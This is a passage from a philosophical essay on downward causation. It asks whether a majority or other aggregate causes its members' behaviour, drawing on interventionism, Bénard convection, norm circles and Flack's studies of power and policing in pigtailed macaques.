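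For a majority, the condition requires that it not matter who holds which opinion. Apart from the complications about an agent's own opinion, the agents in the model satisfy this because they respond only to how many agents hold each opinion. If each agent instead consults nine fixed friends, the condition fails. When 60% of the population holds opinion 1, all nine of agent 17's friends may hold it, or none may, so what agent 17 does is caused by the share among its friends and no longer by the share in the population. If each agent consults nine others at random every time, the condition approximately holds again, because the chance that most of the nine hold opinion 1 is nearly the same whichever 60 agents make up the majority.

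A modeller can satisfy the condition by choosing who meets whom, but whether real people satisfy it is an empirical question. Most people trust some acquaintances more than others, which makes it doubtful that they respond only to numbers. But limited knowledge can have the same effect as indifference to who is in the majority. The philosopher William Wimsatt pointed out to Woodward that if an animal can detect only coarse differences, those differences are what affect its behaviour. Someone who runs from a tiger is responding to the fact that it is a tiger, and the arrangement of its molecules is irrelevant. Similarly, a voter who learns a percentage but no names can't respond to who is in the majority, although the immediate cause of the voter's response is then the published figure.

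Conditional independence also depends on which effect we want to explain, so we need to specify the effect when we ask whether the majority is a cause. We can predict from the share of 0.6 that everyone will eventually hold opinion 1, but we need to know who the 40 dissenters are to predict which agents will switch. The case where the effect is the share's own next value is called closure.

### The majority or the sixty

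List and Menzies (2009), in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, argue that a higher-level cause can even displace a lower-level one. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a pigeon that has learned to peck at all and only red objects pecks at a crimson target. The crimson colour was sufficient for the peck, but the pigeon would also have pecked at a scarlet target, so it seems more accurate to say that it pecked because the target was red.

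On their account, the presence of F causes the presence of G if two conditionals are true:

1. If F were present, G would be present.
2. If F were absent, G would be absent.

We judge whether each conditional is true by looking at the possible situations most similar to the actual one. Redness passes both tests, but crimson fails the second, because in the most similar situations where the target isn't crimson, it is another shade of red and the pigeon still pecks.

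Causes can also be too vague. Suppose a drug cures patients only at doses of 150 mg or more, and a patient recovers after taking exactly 150 mg. According to List and Menzies, the cause was a dose of at least 150 mg. "More than 50 mg" is too vague, because 100 mg wouldn't have worked, and "exactly 150 mg" is too specific, because 200 mg would have.

The same reasoning applies to agent 17's switch. It is too specific to say that the agent switched because those particular 60 agents held opinion 1, or because exactly 60 others did. The fact that at least 50 of the others held opinion 1 passes both tests, so the cause is the majority, not the detailed arrangement of opinions or the exact share.

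List and Menzies call a causal relation realisation-insensitive if the effect would still occur under some small changes in how the cause is realised. They prove that a higher-level cause excludes its lower-level realisation from being a cause exactly when the relation is realisation-insensitive. A lower-level cause can also exclude a higher-level one, which is the direction Kim has in mind. If the pigeon had learned to peck only at crimson, then crimson would be the cause and red would not. If the higher-level relation is realisation-sensitive, both levels can contain a cause. So whether one level excludes another depends on the system, and we can't find out just by thinking about the word "cause".

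List and Menzies's scientific example involves an aggregate much like $m$. Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech recorded neurons in a brain region that encodes a monkey's intention to reach for something. A program used the neurons' average firing rates to predict which of eight targets the monkey would reach for, with 67.5% accuracy. Many different sequences of firing give the same average. List and Menzies assume that a slightly different sequence would have realised the same intention, and conclude that the intention caused the monkey to reach and the particular sequence did not.

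This account relies heavily on judgements of similarity. Jäger (2021), in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, objects that it often makes too many properties count as causes, and that its treatment of similarity includes an unexplained free parameter. List and Menzies let the most similar situations include some that differ slightly from the actual one, but how much they may differ depends on context. Suppose that for agent 17 we include every situation in which between 55 and 65 of the others hold opinion 1. Then "more than 40 others hold opinion 1" counts as a cause of the switch, because agent 17 switches in all of these situations and wouldn't switch if the number fell to 40. But this can't be quite right, since 45 wouldn't have been enough. Widening the range to include 45 fixes this, but we would need an independent reason to widen it.

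Woodward (2014), in *Intervening in the Exclusion Argument*, claims only that we may cite an upper-level cause without losing anything from the explanation, not that a lower-level explanation would be worse. For majorities, this seems safer than the stronger claim, because it lets us say that the majority changed agent 17's mind without denying that the opinions of the 60 agents in it did too.

### The answer to the exclusion argument

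Kim argues that the micro state at noon is already sufficient for what happens next, so the share has no further effect. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies that such arguments are mistaken about what we should hold fixed when we test for causes. In a drug trial, we control for the patients' ages because age might affect recovery independently of the drug. Controlling for the micro state in the same way would mean holding all hundred opinions fixed, changing the share and checking whether agent 17 responds. No one could carry out this test, because the share can't change while every opinion stays the same. The test therefore can't provide evidence that the share has no effect.

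*Downward Causation Defended* (2021) makes the same point about variables that stand in non-causal relations such as supervenience. An experimenter can change the share only by changing some of the opinions that make it up, so those opinions are not a rival explanation that the experiment failed to rule out. The reply needs an exception to the normal rules for experimental controls, and Baumgartner doubts that Woodward's theory can justify one.

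Kim could instead reject the interventionists' idea of causation. He thinks a cause produces or generates its effect, and he takes this to be a stronger relation than dependence. List and Menzies complain that he never explains what production is. If it only means that the cause robustly guarantees the effect, then a man who takes contraceptive pills causes himself not to become pregnant. That is a good objection to treating causes as sufficient conditions, but it doesn't rule out a better account of production. A reductionist can agree with interventionists about what would happen if the majority were smaller and still insist that only individuals produce anything.

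To this extent the disagreement is about what to call a cause. In *The Metaphysics of Causation*, Norton (2022) thinks that all such disputes are about labels, and that philosophical theories of causation have added no facts to the connections scientists discover. He agrees with Woodward that interventionism supports downward causation, and he finds the interventionist label useful because it picks out the processes people can manipulate. Even on this view, it is still a factual question whether people's responses depend on who is in the majority or only on how large it is.

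### When a social explanation needs the aggregate

In *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science*, List and Spiekermann (2013) accept that political phenomena result from the attitudes and behaviour of individuals, but argue that individualist explanations are not always enough. In their view, if a social regularity would persist through changes in which individuals realise it and how, a description of the individuals leaves out something important, and the explanation has to mention the social property. If the regularity depends on the particular individuals, an individualist explanation is enough. They apply this test to ethnic conflict, social networks and international relations.

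An invented case shows how the test works. A town has two ethnic groups and forty clubs with members from both. Whenever a rumour of an attack goes round, club members phone their friends in the other group, find out that it is false and pass this on. Over twenty years almost all the members are replaced, and the town stays calm. Other towns with a similar number of mixed clubs are calm too, although their members are different people. A list of who phoned whom would explain why a particular rumour died out, but it would not show that almost any set of members would have stopped it. The explanation should therefore mention the clubs.

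Now imagine a second town with just as many mixed clubs, where peace depends on a doctor and a priest who trust each other. When the doctor dies, the next rumour leads to a riot, even though the clubs are still there. The right explanation of this town's earlier peace is the trust between those two people.

The test also applies to Ana, who may have joined the strike because of the majority or out of loyalty to her two friends. We need the majority to explain her change of mind only in the first case. We could tell which it was by finding out whether she still joins when the majority is the same size but doesn't include her friends.

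This claim is stronger than Little's, which is only that social scientists may leave out the individual-level story. A reductionist can answer that the robustness has an individual-level explanation, because the clubs prevent riots only if the people in them pick up the phone. List and Spiekermann can agree, since they already accept that individuals' behaviour produces the regularity. Their criterion identifies which facts an explanation has to include, but it doesn't support the idea that a majority has powers beyond those of its members. It is also hard to apply, because it requires cases in which the individuals changed but the aggregate didn't, and opinion polls that question new people each time don't show who changed their minds.

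## The view that wholes constrain their parts in their own right

Interventionists can call a majority a cause while agreeing that all of its influence comes from its members. Some philosophers, physicists and sociologists make the stronger claim that certain wholes have powers of their own, because a whole can limit what its parts are able to do. Their standard physical example is a fluid heated from below.

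### Convection cells

When the bottom of a thin layer of fluid warms up, it becomes lighter and tends to rise. If the temperature difference between bottom and top is small, the fluid's viscosity (its resistance to flowing) keeps it still, and heat simply passes up through it. Above a certain difference, the layer starts to circulate in a regular pattern of rolling currents, known as Bénard cells. Physicists calculate the threshold with the Rayleigh number,

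$$Ra = \frac{g\,\alpha\,\Delta T\,h^3}{\nu\,\kappa}$$

where $g$ is the strength of gravity, $\alpha$ measures how much the fluid expands when it warms, $\Delta T$ is the temperature difference, $h$ is the depth, $\nu$ is the viscosity and $\kappa$ measures how quickly heat spreads. *An Overview of Emergent Order in Far-from-Equilibrium Driven Systems* gives the critical value as 1708 when the fluid sticks to the surfaces above and below it. For a 5-millimetre layer of water at room temperature, that means a difference of about 1°C.

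The philosopher of science Robert Bishop proposed fluid convection as a model of downward causation. In *Downward Causation in Fluid Convection* (2006), he considers it more robust and less speculative than the usual examples. He treats the fluid as many small parcels, or fluid elements. The container, gravity and the heat supply constrain these elements from the start. Once convection cells form, they add a constraint that arises inside the fluid. The layer can no longer stay uniform and still, but an element can now circulate in a roll. In a passage that the blog post *Downward Causation in Fluids?* (2008) quotes, Bishop denies that the elements are "sufficient to fully determine their own motions".

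Similarly, once 60 of the hundred agents hold opinion 1, only the other 40 can still change theirs. The population can then reach only $2^{40}$ of its $2^{100}$ micro states, about one in $10^{18}$, so in Bishop's terms the majority looks like a constraint.

### The supposed gap in the laws

Bishop and the cosmologist George Ellis defend contextual emergence, the theory that the properties and laws of a lower level are necessary but not sufficient for what happens at a higher level. As Schmietendorf explains, they go further and say that even at the micro level, the micro laws only set a range of possible behaviours, which leaves what Ellis calls "causal slack". Higher-level conditions then determine which possibility occurs.

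Ellis (2020), in *The Causal Closure of Physics in Real World Contexts*, puts this in symbols. A theory of some level $L$ takes initial conditions $v$ to outcomes $o$. If a higher level imposes a constraint $C$, the outcome depends on $C$ as well:

$$ET_L(C):\ v \rightarrow o$$

Level $L$ is then not causally complete by itself, and only the two levels together can be. This contradicts the closure premise in Kim's exclusion argument. Ellis's favourite example is a computer, whose transistors obey the same physics whatever program is running, but the program affects which of them switch on.

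Their answer to Kim's circularity objection relies on Aristotle's distinction between kinds of cause. The efficient cause of a statue is the sculptor who makes it, and its formal cause is its shape. Bishop says that a Bénard cell acts on its fluid elements more as a formal cause than an efficient one, and that it does so at the same time as they make it up. Kim's vortex argument works only if causation is transitive, and formal causation needn't be. The stones of an arch give it its shape and the shape keeps each stone in place, but nobody concludes from this that the stones hold themselves up. Schmietendorf objects that nobody has yet worked out how formal and efficient causes fit together in one system.

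Ellis doesn't always treat Bénard cells as a case that needs downward causation. In *Top-down causation and emergence*, he lists them with crystals and flocks of birds among the things that bottom-up processes can produce alone. He thinks a living cell is different because its DNA carries information about the environments in which its ancestors survived.

### What the fluid equations leave out

The equations for convection make it hard to find any slack for a Bénard cell to take up. *Learning nonlinear operators in latent spaces for real-time predictions of complex dynamics* gives them in a standard form:

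$$\frac{D\mathbf{u}}{Dt} = -\frac{1}{\rho_0}\nabla p + \frac{\rho}{\rho_0}\mathbf{g} + \nu\nabla^2\mathbf{u}, \qquad \frac{DT}{Dt} = \kappa\nabla^2 T$$

Here $\mathbf{u}$ is the velocity of a fluid element, $T$ its temperature, $p$ the pressure and $\rho$ the density, which falls as the fluid warms ($\rho_0$ is a reference density). In the first equation, pressure differences, the element's weight and friction with neighbouring fluid change its velocity. The second describes how heat spreads. A further condition is that the fluid doesn't compress.

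No term in these equations stands for a convection cell. A programmer supplies the starting velocities and temperatures and the conditions at the edges, and the cells appear as the simulation runs. Bishop is right that the laws alone don't determine what the fluid will do, since the same laws hold in a cold pan and a hot one. But the programmer only has to add the starting state, the container and the heating. The container and the heating are outside the fluid, so their influence isn't that of a whole on its parts. A convection cell acting on the fluid in it would be a whole influencing its parts, but the programmer doesn't have to add the cells.

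Ellis also argues from symmetry. The basic laws of physics are the same in every direction but a crystal is not, so he concludes that nobody could derive the crystal's behaviour from the laws without adding something from the higher level. This argument leaves out the starting state, which can supply the asymmetry. In the opinion model, the agents' rule treats opinions 0 and 1 alike, yet the population all ends up at 1 because of the starting opinions, 60 against 40, which are part of the micro state. The exclusion argument relies on the laws together with such a state, not on the laws alone.

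The opinion model's rule doesn't determine which agent has the next turn, and neither does the majority. Each agent has a 1% chance of being next whether $m$ is 0.6 or 0.9.

Defenders of contextual emergence can reply that a complete set of equations is only a model, and that nature may be less complete. This is fair, but it also counts against Bishop. *Downward Causation in Fluids?* questions whether he can draw conclusions about real causes from a mathematical picture of fluid elements. We would have evidence of a gap in the micro laws if equations that work well for still fluid gave wrong answers once the cells had formed, however accurately we measured the fluid's state. Bishop's case doesn't rest on such a failure. Schmietendorf calls it speculative to assume that large-scale constraints neatly fill a gap in these laws.

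### Norm circles and roles

A sociologist can believe in the power of social structures without assuming any such gap. Elder-Vass (2010), in *Normative institutions*, a chapter of his book *The Causal Power of Social Structures*, argues that social structure is best understood as the causal powers of social groups. He defines an emergent power as one that no part has individually and that the parts together would lack if they weren't related in a certain way. He thinks the parts and their relations can fully explain such powers, and he doubts that strongly emergent powers exist.

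His main example is the norm circle, a group of people committed to upholding a norm together. In a passage quoted in *Against 'norm circles'* (Carrigan 2014), he says they may do this by advocating a practice, rewarding people who follow it, punishing people who don't, or conspicuously following it themselves. Members therefore know they have an incentive to conform. Carrigan sees an advantage in replacing a vague appeal to "social normativity" with the powers of particular groups.

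Imagine ten shopkeepers on the same street who all think that shops should close on Sundays, but who never discuss it and wouldn't comment if one of them opened. In a bad month, three of them open anyway. Now suppose the same ten, with the same belief, praise one another for closing and stop speaking to anyone who opens. In an equally bad month, all ten stay closed. The people and their beliefs about Sunday trading haven't changed, so the difference must come from how they treat one another. Elder-Vass would say that this circle of shopkeepers has a power to increase conformity that the ten unconnected shopkeepers lacked.

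He gives a similar account of roles. A manager can dismiss an employee only because of her role in a company. She has learned what the role requires, and when she acts in it, he says, the company acts through her. Without the company, the role would not exist and she would behave differently.

Hansson Wahlberg (2014), in *Elder-Vass on the Causal Power of Social Structures*, replies that none of this conflicts with individualism, since no sensible individualist denies that people do things because of their relations with others. Elder-Vass also holds that a description of the whole and a description of its related parts refer to the same thing. If so, the norm circle's influence on a shopkeeper is just her neighbours' influence on her. Hansson Wahlberg objects that Elder-Vass compares related people with unrelated people, which shows only that relations matter. To show that a group has a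 power in its own right, Elder-Vass would have to hold both the people and their relations fixed and find that the group contributed something more.

This objection succeeds against the claim that norm circles do anything beyond what their related members do. But the test, like the exclusion argument, is so strict that individuals would fail it too, since it is hard to see what a shopkeeper adds to her cells and their arrangement.

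Hansson Wahlberg adds that the members need only share the relevant beliefs and commitments and think that they belong to a circle, whether or not there is also an entity called the circle. *Redefining emergence* (2024) agrees that Elder-Vass has trouble answering reductionists and proposes contextual emergence instead. That would give sociologists a bolder claim, but they would have to find the gap that the fluid equations don't seem to contain.

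Elder-Vass's account is less useful for majorities than it first appears. He distinguishes emergent properties from resultant ones, which a collection has regardless of how its members are related. His social example of a resultant property is a demographic distribution. The share $m$ is also resultant, because it would still be 0.6 if the hundred agents had never met. A majority whose members pressed their opinion on one another could be a norm circle, but its power would come from that pressure and not from its being a majority.

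Gebbie (2026), in *A Simple Hierarchical Causality Primer*, reaches the same verdict by a more formal route. A transition kernel $K(x' \mid x)$ gives the probability that a system in state $x$ will move to state $x'$. On Gebbie's definition, there is top-down causation when a role at a higher level restricts which kernels the lower level can have,

$$K \in D(X)$$

where $X$ is the state of the higher level and $D(X)$ is the set of kernels that the role permits. The restriction has to work through some interface, such as a rule, a signal or an incentive, and it must not follow from aggregation alone. The agents' majority fails this test, since computing $m$ is only aggregation and the agents follow the same rule whatever its value. A stock exchange that suspends some kinds of trading when prices fall too fast would pass. But the exchange acts through staff and computers, and a modeller could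 include these in the micro state. The restriction would then be one more interaction among the parts.

### Structures that were there first

The sociologist Margaret Archer puts more weight on time. Her "morphogenetic" approach divides social life into cycles in which people inherit structures from earlier people, act within them, and so preserve or change them for whoever comes next. In their published exchange about culture, Archer and Elder-Vass agree that individuals face something external to them. Archer thinks it is a stock of ideas with objective content, while Elder-Vass thinks it is pressure from norm circles.

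One of Archer's examples, a literacy campaign, involves an aggregate. Suppose everyone who can read teaches one other person each year. If 5% of the population can read at the start, the share doubles to 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%, and everyone can read after five years, compared with two years if the share starts at 40%. The campaign's organizers can't choose the starting share, because it depends on who went to school decades earlier.

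Archer's emphasis on time avoids Kim's circle, since the structure comes before the actions it influences, but it doesn't rebut the exclusion argument. The starting share of literate people matters because it determines how many teachers are available, and a list of who can read contains the same information. Her account also fits inherited laws and languages better than it fits a majority of current opinions. A newcomer may meet a majority she didn't help form, but she wasn't part of it either, so this is an ordinary case of some people influencing another.

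### Many ways to be a church

Keith Sawyer, a social scientist, bases his argument on multiple realisation, the fact that very different arrangements of individuals can produce the same social property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his example of "being a church", which takes different forms in different cultures. On an influential account of reduction, a theory about churches reduces to a theory about individuals only if we can match the term "church" with a single description of individuals and derive the social theory from the individual one. If the only match is an endless list of alternatives (these people with these beliefs, or those people with those rituals), the reduction fails. Sawyer concludes that social science needs social explanations.

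A share of 0.6 can be realised in a vast number of ways, but one short formula covers them all, so a large number of realisations does not by itself block the reduction. Churches are harder to reduce because their realisations seem to have no such formula in common. Sawyer's argument therefore has some force for churches and revolutions, but very little for majorities.

Even for churches, it is better evidence about theories than about causes. Perhaps no single description of individuals fits every church, but particular people may still do everything a particular church does. The encyclopedia also notes philosophers' criticisms of this account of reduction, which weaken arguments that depend on it.

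### Where the agents' rules come from

Defenders of this view can answer in another way the objection that the micro dynamics leave no gap for the whole to fill. Opinion models specify those dynamics completely because a modeller gave each agent a fixed rule, but real people learn their rules, partly from the groups they belong to. Ellis says that society instils roles in individuals and that these roles become a core part of their psychology. If the whole has helped to form the agents, its influence is already present in the "individual" dispositions that a reductionist starts from.

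This is a good objection to models with fixed agents. But a modeller can let the rules change as well. If $\theta_i$ stands for agent $i$'s dispositions, the model becomes

$$x_i(t+1) = f\big(x(t), \theta_i(t)\big), \qquad \theta_i(t+1) = h\big(x(t), \theta_i(t)\big)$$

The first equation describes how an agent forms opinions, and the second describes how living among the others changes the way it forms them. As in the reductionists' reply to Little, the micro state now includes dispositions, and there is again no gap in the causal account at that level. Suppose that a shopkeeper's daughter comes to believe, through years of teaching by her parents and neighbours, that Sunday trading is wrong, and this belief later affects what she does with her own shop. At each step, earlier events cause later ones in the ordinary way.

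Hodgson, whose own account centers on the shaping of preferences, came to much the same conclusion. He had always accepted what he called Sperry's Rule, which says that higher-level phenomena don't interfere with the causal relations among lower-level ones. Under this rule, people's own aspirations, dispositions and constraints explain what they do, and institutions help explain how they came to have them. Partly influenced by Craver and Bechtel, he decided that direct causation between levels had never been part of his view.

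## The view that agents adjust to their own estimates of the aggregate

In Hodgson's later view, institutions change people through people's own habits and aspirations. Jessica Flack describes a similar but more specific route from a whole to its parts, in which individuals jointly produce an aggregate, each estimates it, and they adjust their behaviour to their estimates. Flack calls this adjustment tuning and thinks it distinguishes downward causation from simple feedback. A traffic jam slows a driver even if she has no idea how long the queue is. But if she looks ahead, guesses that the whole road is full and turns off, she has tuned her behaviour to an estimate of the traffic.

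Flack wants a definition that biologists can apply to real systems, and she leaves aside the question of when tuning meets a strict definition of causation. She therefore doesn't try to refute the exclusion argument. She does answer the worry that a pattern can't do anything because it isn't a material thing. On her account the pattern doesn't have to act, because the components perceive it and adjust their own behavior.

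### Coarse-graining without a scientist

Physicists coarse-grain a gas when they replace the speeds of its molecules with a single temperature. They do this from outside the system, and the molecules don't use the result. Animals can do something similar from inside. A monkey that has fought the same rival twenty times may remember only that it usually loses. Flack calls this endogenous coarse-graining, meaning that the system's own components do it. Like the physicists' version, it combines many events or individuals into one quantity, as an average does. The component can then predict what will happen without tracking every cause. Flack adds that living things make mistakes and have limited data, so their coarse-grainings are unlikely to capture the details as faithfully as a temperature does.

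This narrows down which aggregates could matter. In the model of a hundred agents, anyone can compute the share of opinion 1 among the even-numbered agents. But no agent estimates that share, so on Flack's account it can't be a downward cause. In slightly simplified form, her scheme is

$$S(t) = C\big(M(t)\big), \qquad M_i(t+1) = D_i\big(\hat S_i(t),\, E(t)\big)$$

Here $M$ lists what each individual is doing, and $C$ is the process that combines their behaviour into the aggregate $S$. Individual $i$ forms an estimate $\hat S_i$ of the aggregate, and $D_i$ is the rule by which it responds to that estimate and to its surroundings $E$. For a majority, $M$ would be the list of opinions and $S$ the share $m$.

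### A weak form and a strong form

The weak form, which Flack calls apparent downward causation, requires only that a few components tune their behaviour to estimates of an aggregate. These estimates can differ from one another and can be wrong. Flack's earlier paper, *Multiple time-scales and the developmental dynamics of social systems* (2012), was stricter, holding that an aggregate could affect individuals only if they could estimate it reasonably well.

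The strong form is effective downward causation. It has five criteria, which Widler and colleagues later applied to their opinion model:

1. The aggregate changes slowly and predicts the future state of the system.
2. Small disturbances don't alter it much.
3. Nearly all the components use estimates of it when they make decisions.
4. The components largely agree in their estimates.
5. As the estimates converge, the mutual information between the aggregate and the components' behaviour increases. (Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.)

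The components can agree about the aggregate and still respond to it differently. A weak monkey and a strong one may agree on who is powerful, but the weak one keeps out of fights while the strong one breaks them up. Flack thinks very uniform responses would be risky because they would make the whole system more sensitive to disturbances.

The hundred agents easily pass the weak test if counting the others qualifies as estimating the share. Agents who consult nine fixed friends are harder to classify. An agent who treats the friends as a sample of the population is estimating the majority, but one who only wants to agree with them would behave identically without estimating it.

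A group can also produce an aggregate that none of its members adjust to. Ramos-Fernandez, Smith Aguilar and colleagues (2020), in *Collective Computation in Animal Fission-Fusion Dynamics*, studied 47 spider monkeys in Mexico that kept splitting into subgroups and rejoining. A monkey's decision to stay or leave depended on whether several particular companions were present. Together, these decisions produced a range of subgroup sizes that let the monkeys use scattered fruit efficiently. But the researchers looked only for influences between pairs, so they had no evidence that any monkey responded to the range of sizes.

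### From fights to power

Flack's main example is a captive group of 84 pigtailed macaques, 48 of them socially mature, at the Yerkes primate centre in Georgia. She observed them from June to October 1998. On her account, the group produces a distribution of power, where an animal's power is the degree to which group members agree that it can win fights.

Size, experience and allies largely determine which animal wins a fight, but a stronger animal may lose when it is tired or when its rival has help nearby. After losing often enough, the weaker animal begins to bare its teeth silently at the stronger one. Flack and de Waal (2007) report that the meaning of this signal depends on context. During a fight it means that the animal is giving way now, and in a peaceful moment it means that the animal accepts a subordinate role in future too. The peaceful signal goes almost entirely in one direction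 within a pair. It sums up a history of fights in a single message, and the pair fight less once the weaker animal has given it.

All these signals form a network, in which each animal receives signals from some of the others. To calculate power, Flack, de Waal and Krakauer (2005), in *Social Structure, Robustness, and Policing Cost in a Cognitively Sophisticated Species*, multiply the number of signals an animal receives by a measure of how evenly they come from different senders:

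$$\text{power}_i = T_i \times H_i, \qquad H_i = -\sum_j r_{ij} \log r_{ij}$$

$T_i$ is the total number of signals animal $i$ receives, and $r_{ij}$ is the fraction that comes from animal $j$. With logarithms to base 2, a monkey that gets 40 signals from a single sender scores 0, because one animal's opinion isn't a consensus. If the 40 signals come equally from four senders, it scores 80.

Brush, Krakauer and Flack (2013), in *A Family of Algorithms for Computing Consensus about Node State*, found that multiplying the number of signals a monkey receives by the number of senders works about as well as a formula with logarithms, which monkeys seem unlikely to calculate. This product accounted for 78% of the variation in how much aggression animals met when they intervened in fights, compared with 41% for the number of senders alone. An animal could roughly estimate the product by keeping track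 of how often others signal to it and how many of them do.

The scores averaged 81 and ranged from 0 to 1,101. Most animals had similar scores, and a few had very high ones. According to Flack and colleagues, this skew makes policing possible. An animal polices a fight when it steps in without taking sides, for example by standing between the opponents. This is normally dangerous because either opponent may turn on the animal that intervenes. The group made 447 attempts at policing, and 42% of them calmed or ended the fight. Three adult males and the top-ranking female made most of the successful attempts. Among the twelve animals with above-average power, those with more power policed more effectively and received less aggression in return, although the top male's extreme score strongly influences these results. Power predicted little among the other animals.

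Flack and colleagues also built a simple model in which animals with very high power do the policing. As power became more unequal, the expected harm from conflict rose at first and fell only once the inequality was large. Rhesus macaques seem to fit this pattern. Power appears to be more evenly spread among them, and high-ranking animals reportedly tend to make fights worse when they intervene.

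The distribution of power clearly predicts which monkeys can police with little risk, but that doesn't yet show that any monkey estimates it. Two fighting animals may leave a big male alone because each has learned to fear him, in which case his power score predicts their behaviour only because it adds up many such fears. The male's own decision to police is better evidence that monkeys adjust to an estimate of power, and power accounted for almost half of the variation in how often animals policed. But he could also have learned from experience that nobody bites him. Flack and her colleagues infer the monkeys' estimates from their behaviour, and in 2012 she was still investigating what rules of thumb they might use.

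### How fast each layer changes

An estimate of power is useful only if the animal can act on it before power changes. Flack observed fights between 761 pairs over four months and recorded 292 changes in the result from one fight to the next. Of the 704 pairs that exchanged peaceful signals, only two reversed the direction of their signalling. She calculates that signalling relationships changed about 165 times more slowly than fight outcomes, though the counts give a ratio nearer 135. Either way, a single signal predicts the next fight better than the result of the last one does.

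Power should change even more slowly, since an animal's score depends on many relationships at once. Ramos-Fernandez and colleagues describe fights as fast, signalling as slow and the power structure as slowest. But Flack didn't have enough data to measure how quickly the power structure changes. The four months could hardly have provided enough, because she defines the period as stable on the grounds that no reversed signal changed any animal's power score.

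She also expects power to become less useful if it changes too slowly, since it would stop reflecting who can win. Two animals sometimes still fight after they have exchanged signals, which gives a growing youngster a chance to overturn the relationship. The difference in speed helps explain why monkeys would rely on power, but whether it is evidence of downward causation is a separate question.

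### Taking the police away

During the same months, Flack and her colleagues tested what policing does for the group by removing three of its four adult males, all powerful policers. They removed the males for ten hours once every two weeks, on randomly chosen days. The males stayed in the indoor housing, where they could see and hear the others but had little physical contact with them. The researchers began observing two hours after each removal, to let the animals settle. They observed the group for 78 hours without the males and for 156 hours on days when they did not intervene.

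Flack, Krakauer and de Waal (2005), in *Robustness mechanisms in primate societies*, found that animals that intervened in fights became more aggressive when the males were away. Biting became more common, and a second animal more often joined the first in an attack. Friendly contact followed 17% of conflicts instead of 25%, and the animals groomed and played less. No other animal took over the policing. There were about seven conflicts an hour in both conditions, so the difference was mostly in how fights developed and what followed them.

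The effect on social networks is harder to measure, because removing three animals leaves the others with fewer partners even if none of them changes its behaviour. In *Policing stabilizes construction of social niches in primates*, Flack, Girvan and colleagues (2006) therefore deleted the three males from the records of normal days and compared the resulting networks with those from days when the males were actually absent. The remaining animals groomed and played with significantly fewer partners on the removal days. The animals they sat near also formed tighter cliques, but the number of partners they sat in contact with did not change significantly.

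The researchers considered whether the removals had started a struggle over the vacant ranks, but in that case subordinate animals should have challenged dominant ones more often, and they did so less often. A low-ranking female also left the group permanently because of illness, and her absence had no comparable effect. Her absence is only a partial control, because one sick female differs from three healthy males in more than rank.

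The 2005 paper concludes that the power structure "feeds back down to the individual level" by making policing possible. The experiment gives good evidence that these males affect how the rest of the group behaves. It can't show that the distribution of power does, because the researchers removed individuals and did not alter the distribution alone. Each removal also took away the males' physical presence, alliances and friendships. And since the other animals could still see and hear the males, the consensus about their strength may well have survived. In that case the experiment stopped the policing but left power more or less unchanged.

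A cleaner test would leave all the animals in place and change only what they think of one another, so that three equally strong males no longer had a consensus in their favour. If those males then stopped policing, or met more aggression when they tried, power itself would be a much more likely cause. It is hard to see how anyone could do this with monkeys, but it would be easier with people, because an experimenter can use false information to change their beliefs about one another.

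### Norms that enter the mind

Researchers who simulate societies have a parallel idea about norms, which they call immergence and distinguish from emergence. *Loops in Social Dynamics* defines immergence as a process in which a social phenomenon changes something inside the agents who produce it, and so makes the phenomenon much more likely to recur. *Emergent and Immergent Effects in Complex Social Systems*, by Conte, Andrighetto and colleagues, illustrates emergence with Schelling's model of segregation, in which residents produce a segregated city but segregation never becomes part of the rules they follow. The paper then discusses how the social level affects the individual.

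Suppose commuters on an escalator stand on the right because each copies the person in front. Standing on the right is then only a regularity. Once a commuter concludes that people ought to stand on the right, she does it even on an empty escalator and complains to tourists who block the left. In *The Immergence of Norms in Agent Worlds*, Conte, Andrighetto and Campennì argue that norms emerge because, and to the extent that, they enter agents' minds in this way. They define norms as commands that agents recognise, represent and reason about. In *On the Immergence of Norms*, Andrighetto, Campenni and colleagues (2007) describe a component of a simulated agent that lets the agent recognise and conform to existing norms, and sometimes introduce new ones.

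Both accounts require the social level to work through something inside the individual. But immergence also requires the phenomenon to reinforce itself, which tuning doesn't. A voter who learns what the majority thinks and votes the other way out of stubbornness has tuned her behaviour to the majority while making it smaller. What enters the mind differs too. A monkey's estimate of its power can be too high or too low, whereas "stand on the right" is an instruction rather than an estimate.

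The simulations show that norms could influence people in this way. They are weaker evidence that norms actually do, because the programmers gave the agents the ability to recognise norms.

### The estimate or the aggregate

If each animal responds to an estimate in its own brain, a critic can say that the estimate, not the aggregate, is the cause. The Santa Fe Institute, where Flack works, almost concedes this in *New paper answers causation conundrum*, its summary of her proposal. It says that effective downward causation makes it seem as if the higher level causes the behaviour, when "really" the components are using coarse-grained variables to guide their decisions. In a 2014 essay that Krakauer reprints in *Worlds Hidden in Plain Sight*, Flack similarly warns that a system that becomes more predictable can look like downward causation until someone carefully analyses the bottom-up mechanisms.

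The obvious reply is that the estimates track the aggregate. A heater switches on because of a thermostat's reading, but the reading depends on the room's temperature, so the temperature still affects the heater. Similarly, if a monkey's estimate of its power rises and falls with its actual power, then its power affects its behaviour through the estimate. An interventionist would accept this, provided that it makes no difference how the power is realised.

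A reductionist can reasonably reply that the monkey bases its estimate on the signals it has received, and that researchers calculate its power score from those same signals. We can therefore explain the estimate by listing the signals, without mentioning the score, just as we could list the 99 opinions instead of giving their sum. But the score might matter more than the list, for a reason similar to the one Wimsatt gives about animals that detect only coarse differences. In Flack's version, a monkey may remember only roughly how many signals it gets and how widely they are spread, and forget most of the rest. If so, a different set of senders that gave the monkey the same score would have the same effect on it. An experimenter could test this by changing who signals to a monkey while keeping its score constant.

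### When the estimates are wrong

Flack's weak form allows estimates to be wrong, but some errors stop the aggregate from affecting the agents and others don't. Suppose the hundred agents, with a share of 0.6, now each follow their own estimate of the majority, and every agent underestimates the share by 0.15. They all believe it is 0.45, so they adopt opinion 0 and the real majority loses. But if the share had been 0.7, they would have believed it was 0.55 and adopted opinion 1. The real share still affects what they do, even though they always get it wrong.

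Suppose instead that the agents rely on a newspaper that prints 45% every day, whatever the share is. They adopt opinion 0 again, but they would also have done so at a share of 0.7 or 0.9, so the majority itself has no influence. If the newspaper printed 60% every day, the agents' estimates would be correct at the start, but the real share would still have no effect on them.

It therefore matters whether the estimates would change if the aggregate did, not whether they are accurate. Flack's weak form doesn't distinguish between these cases, since the agents adjust to estimates of the majority in all of them. It seems too lenient a test of whether a majority affects its members, though it may be a reasonable test of whether ideas about a majority do.

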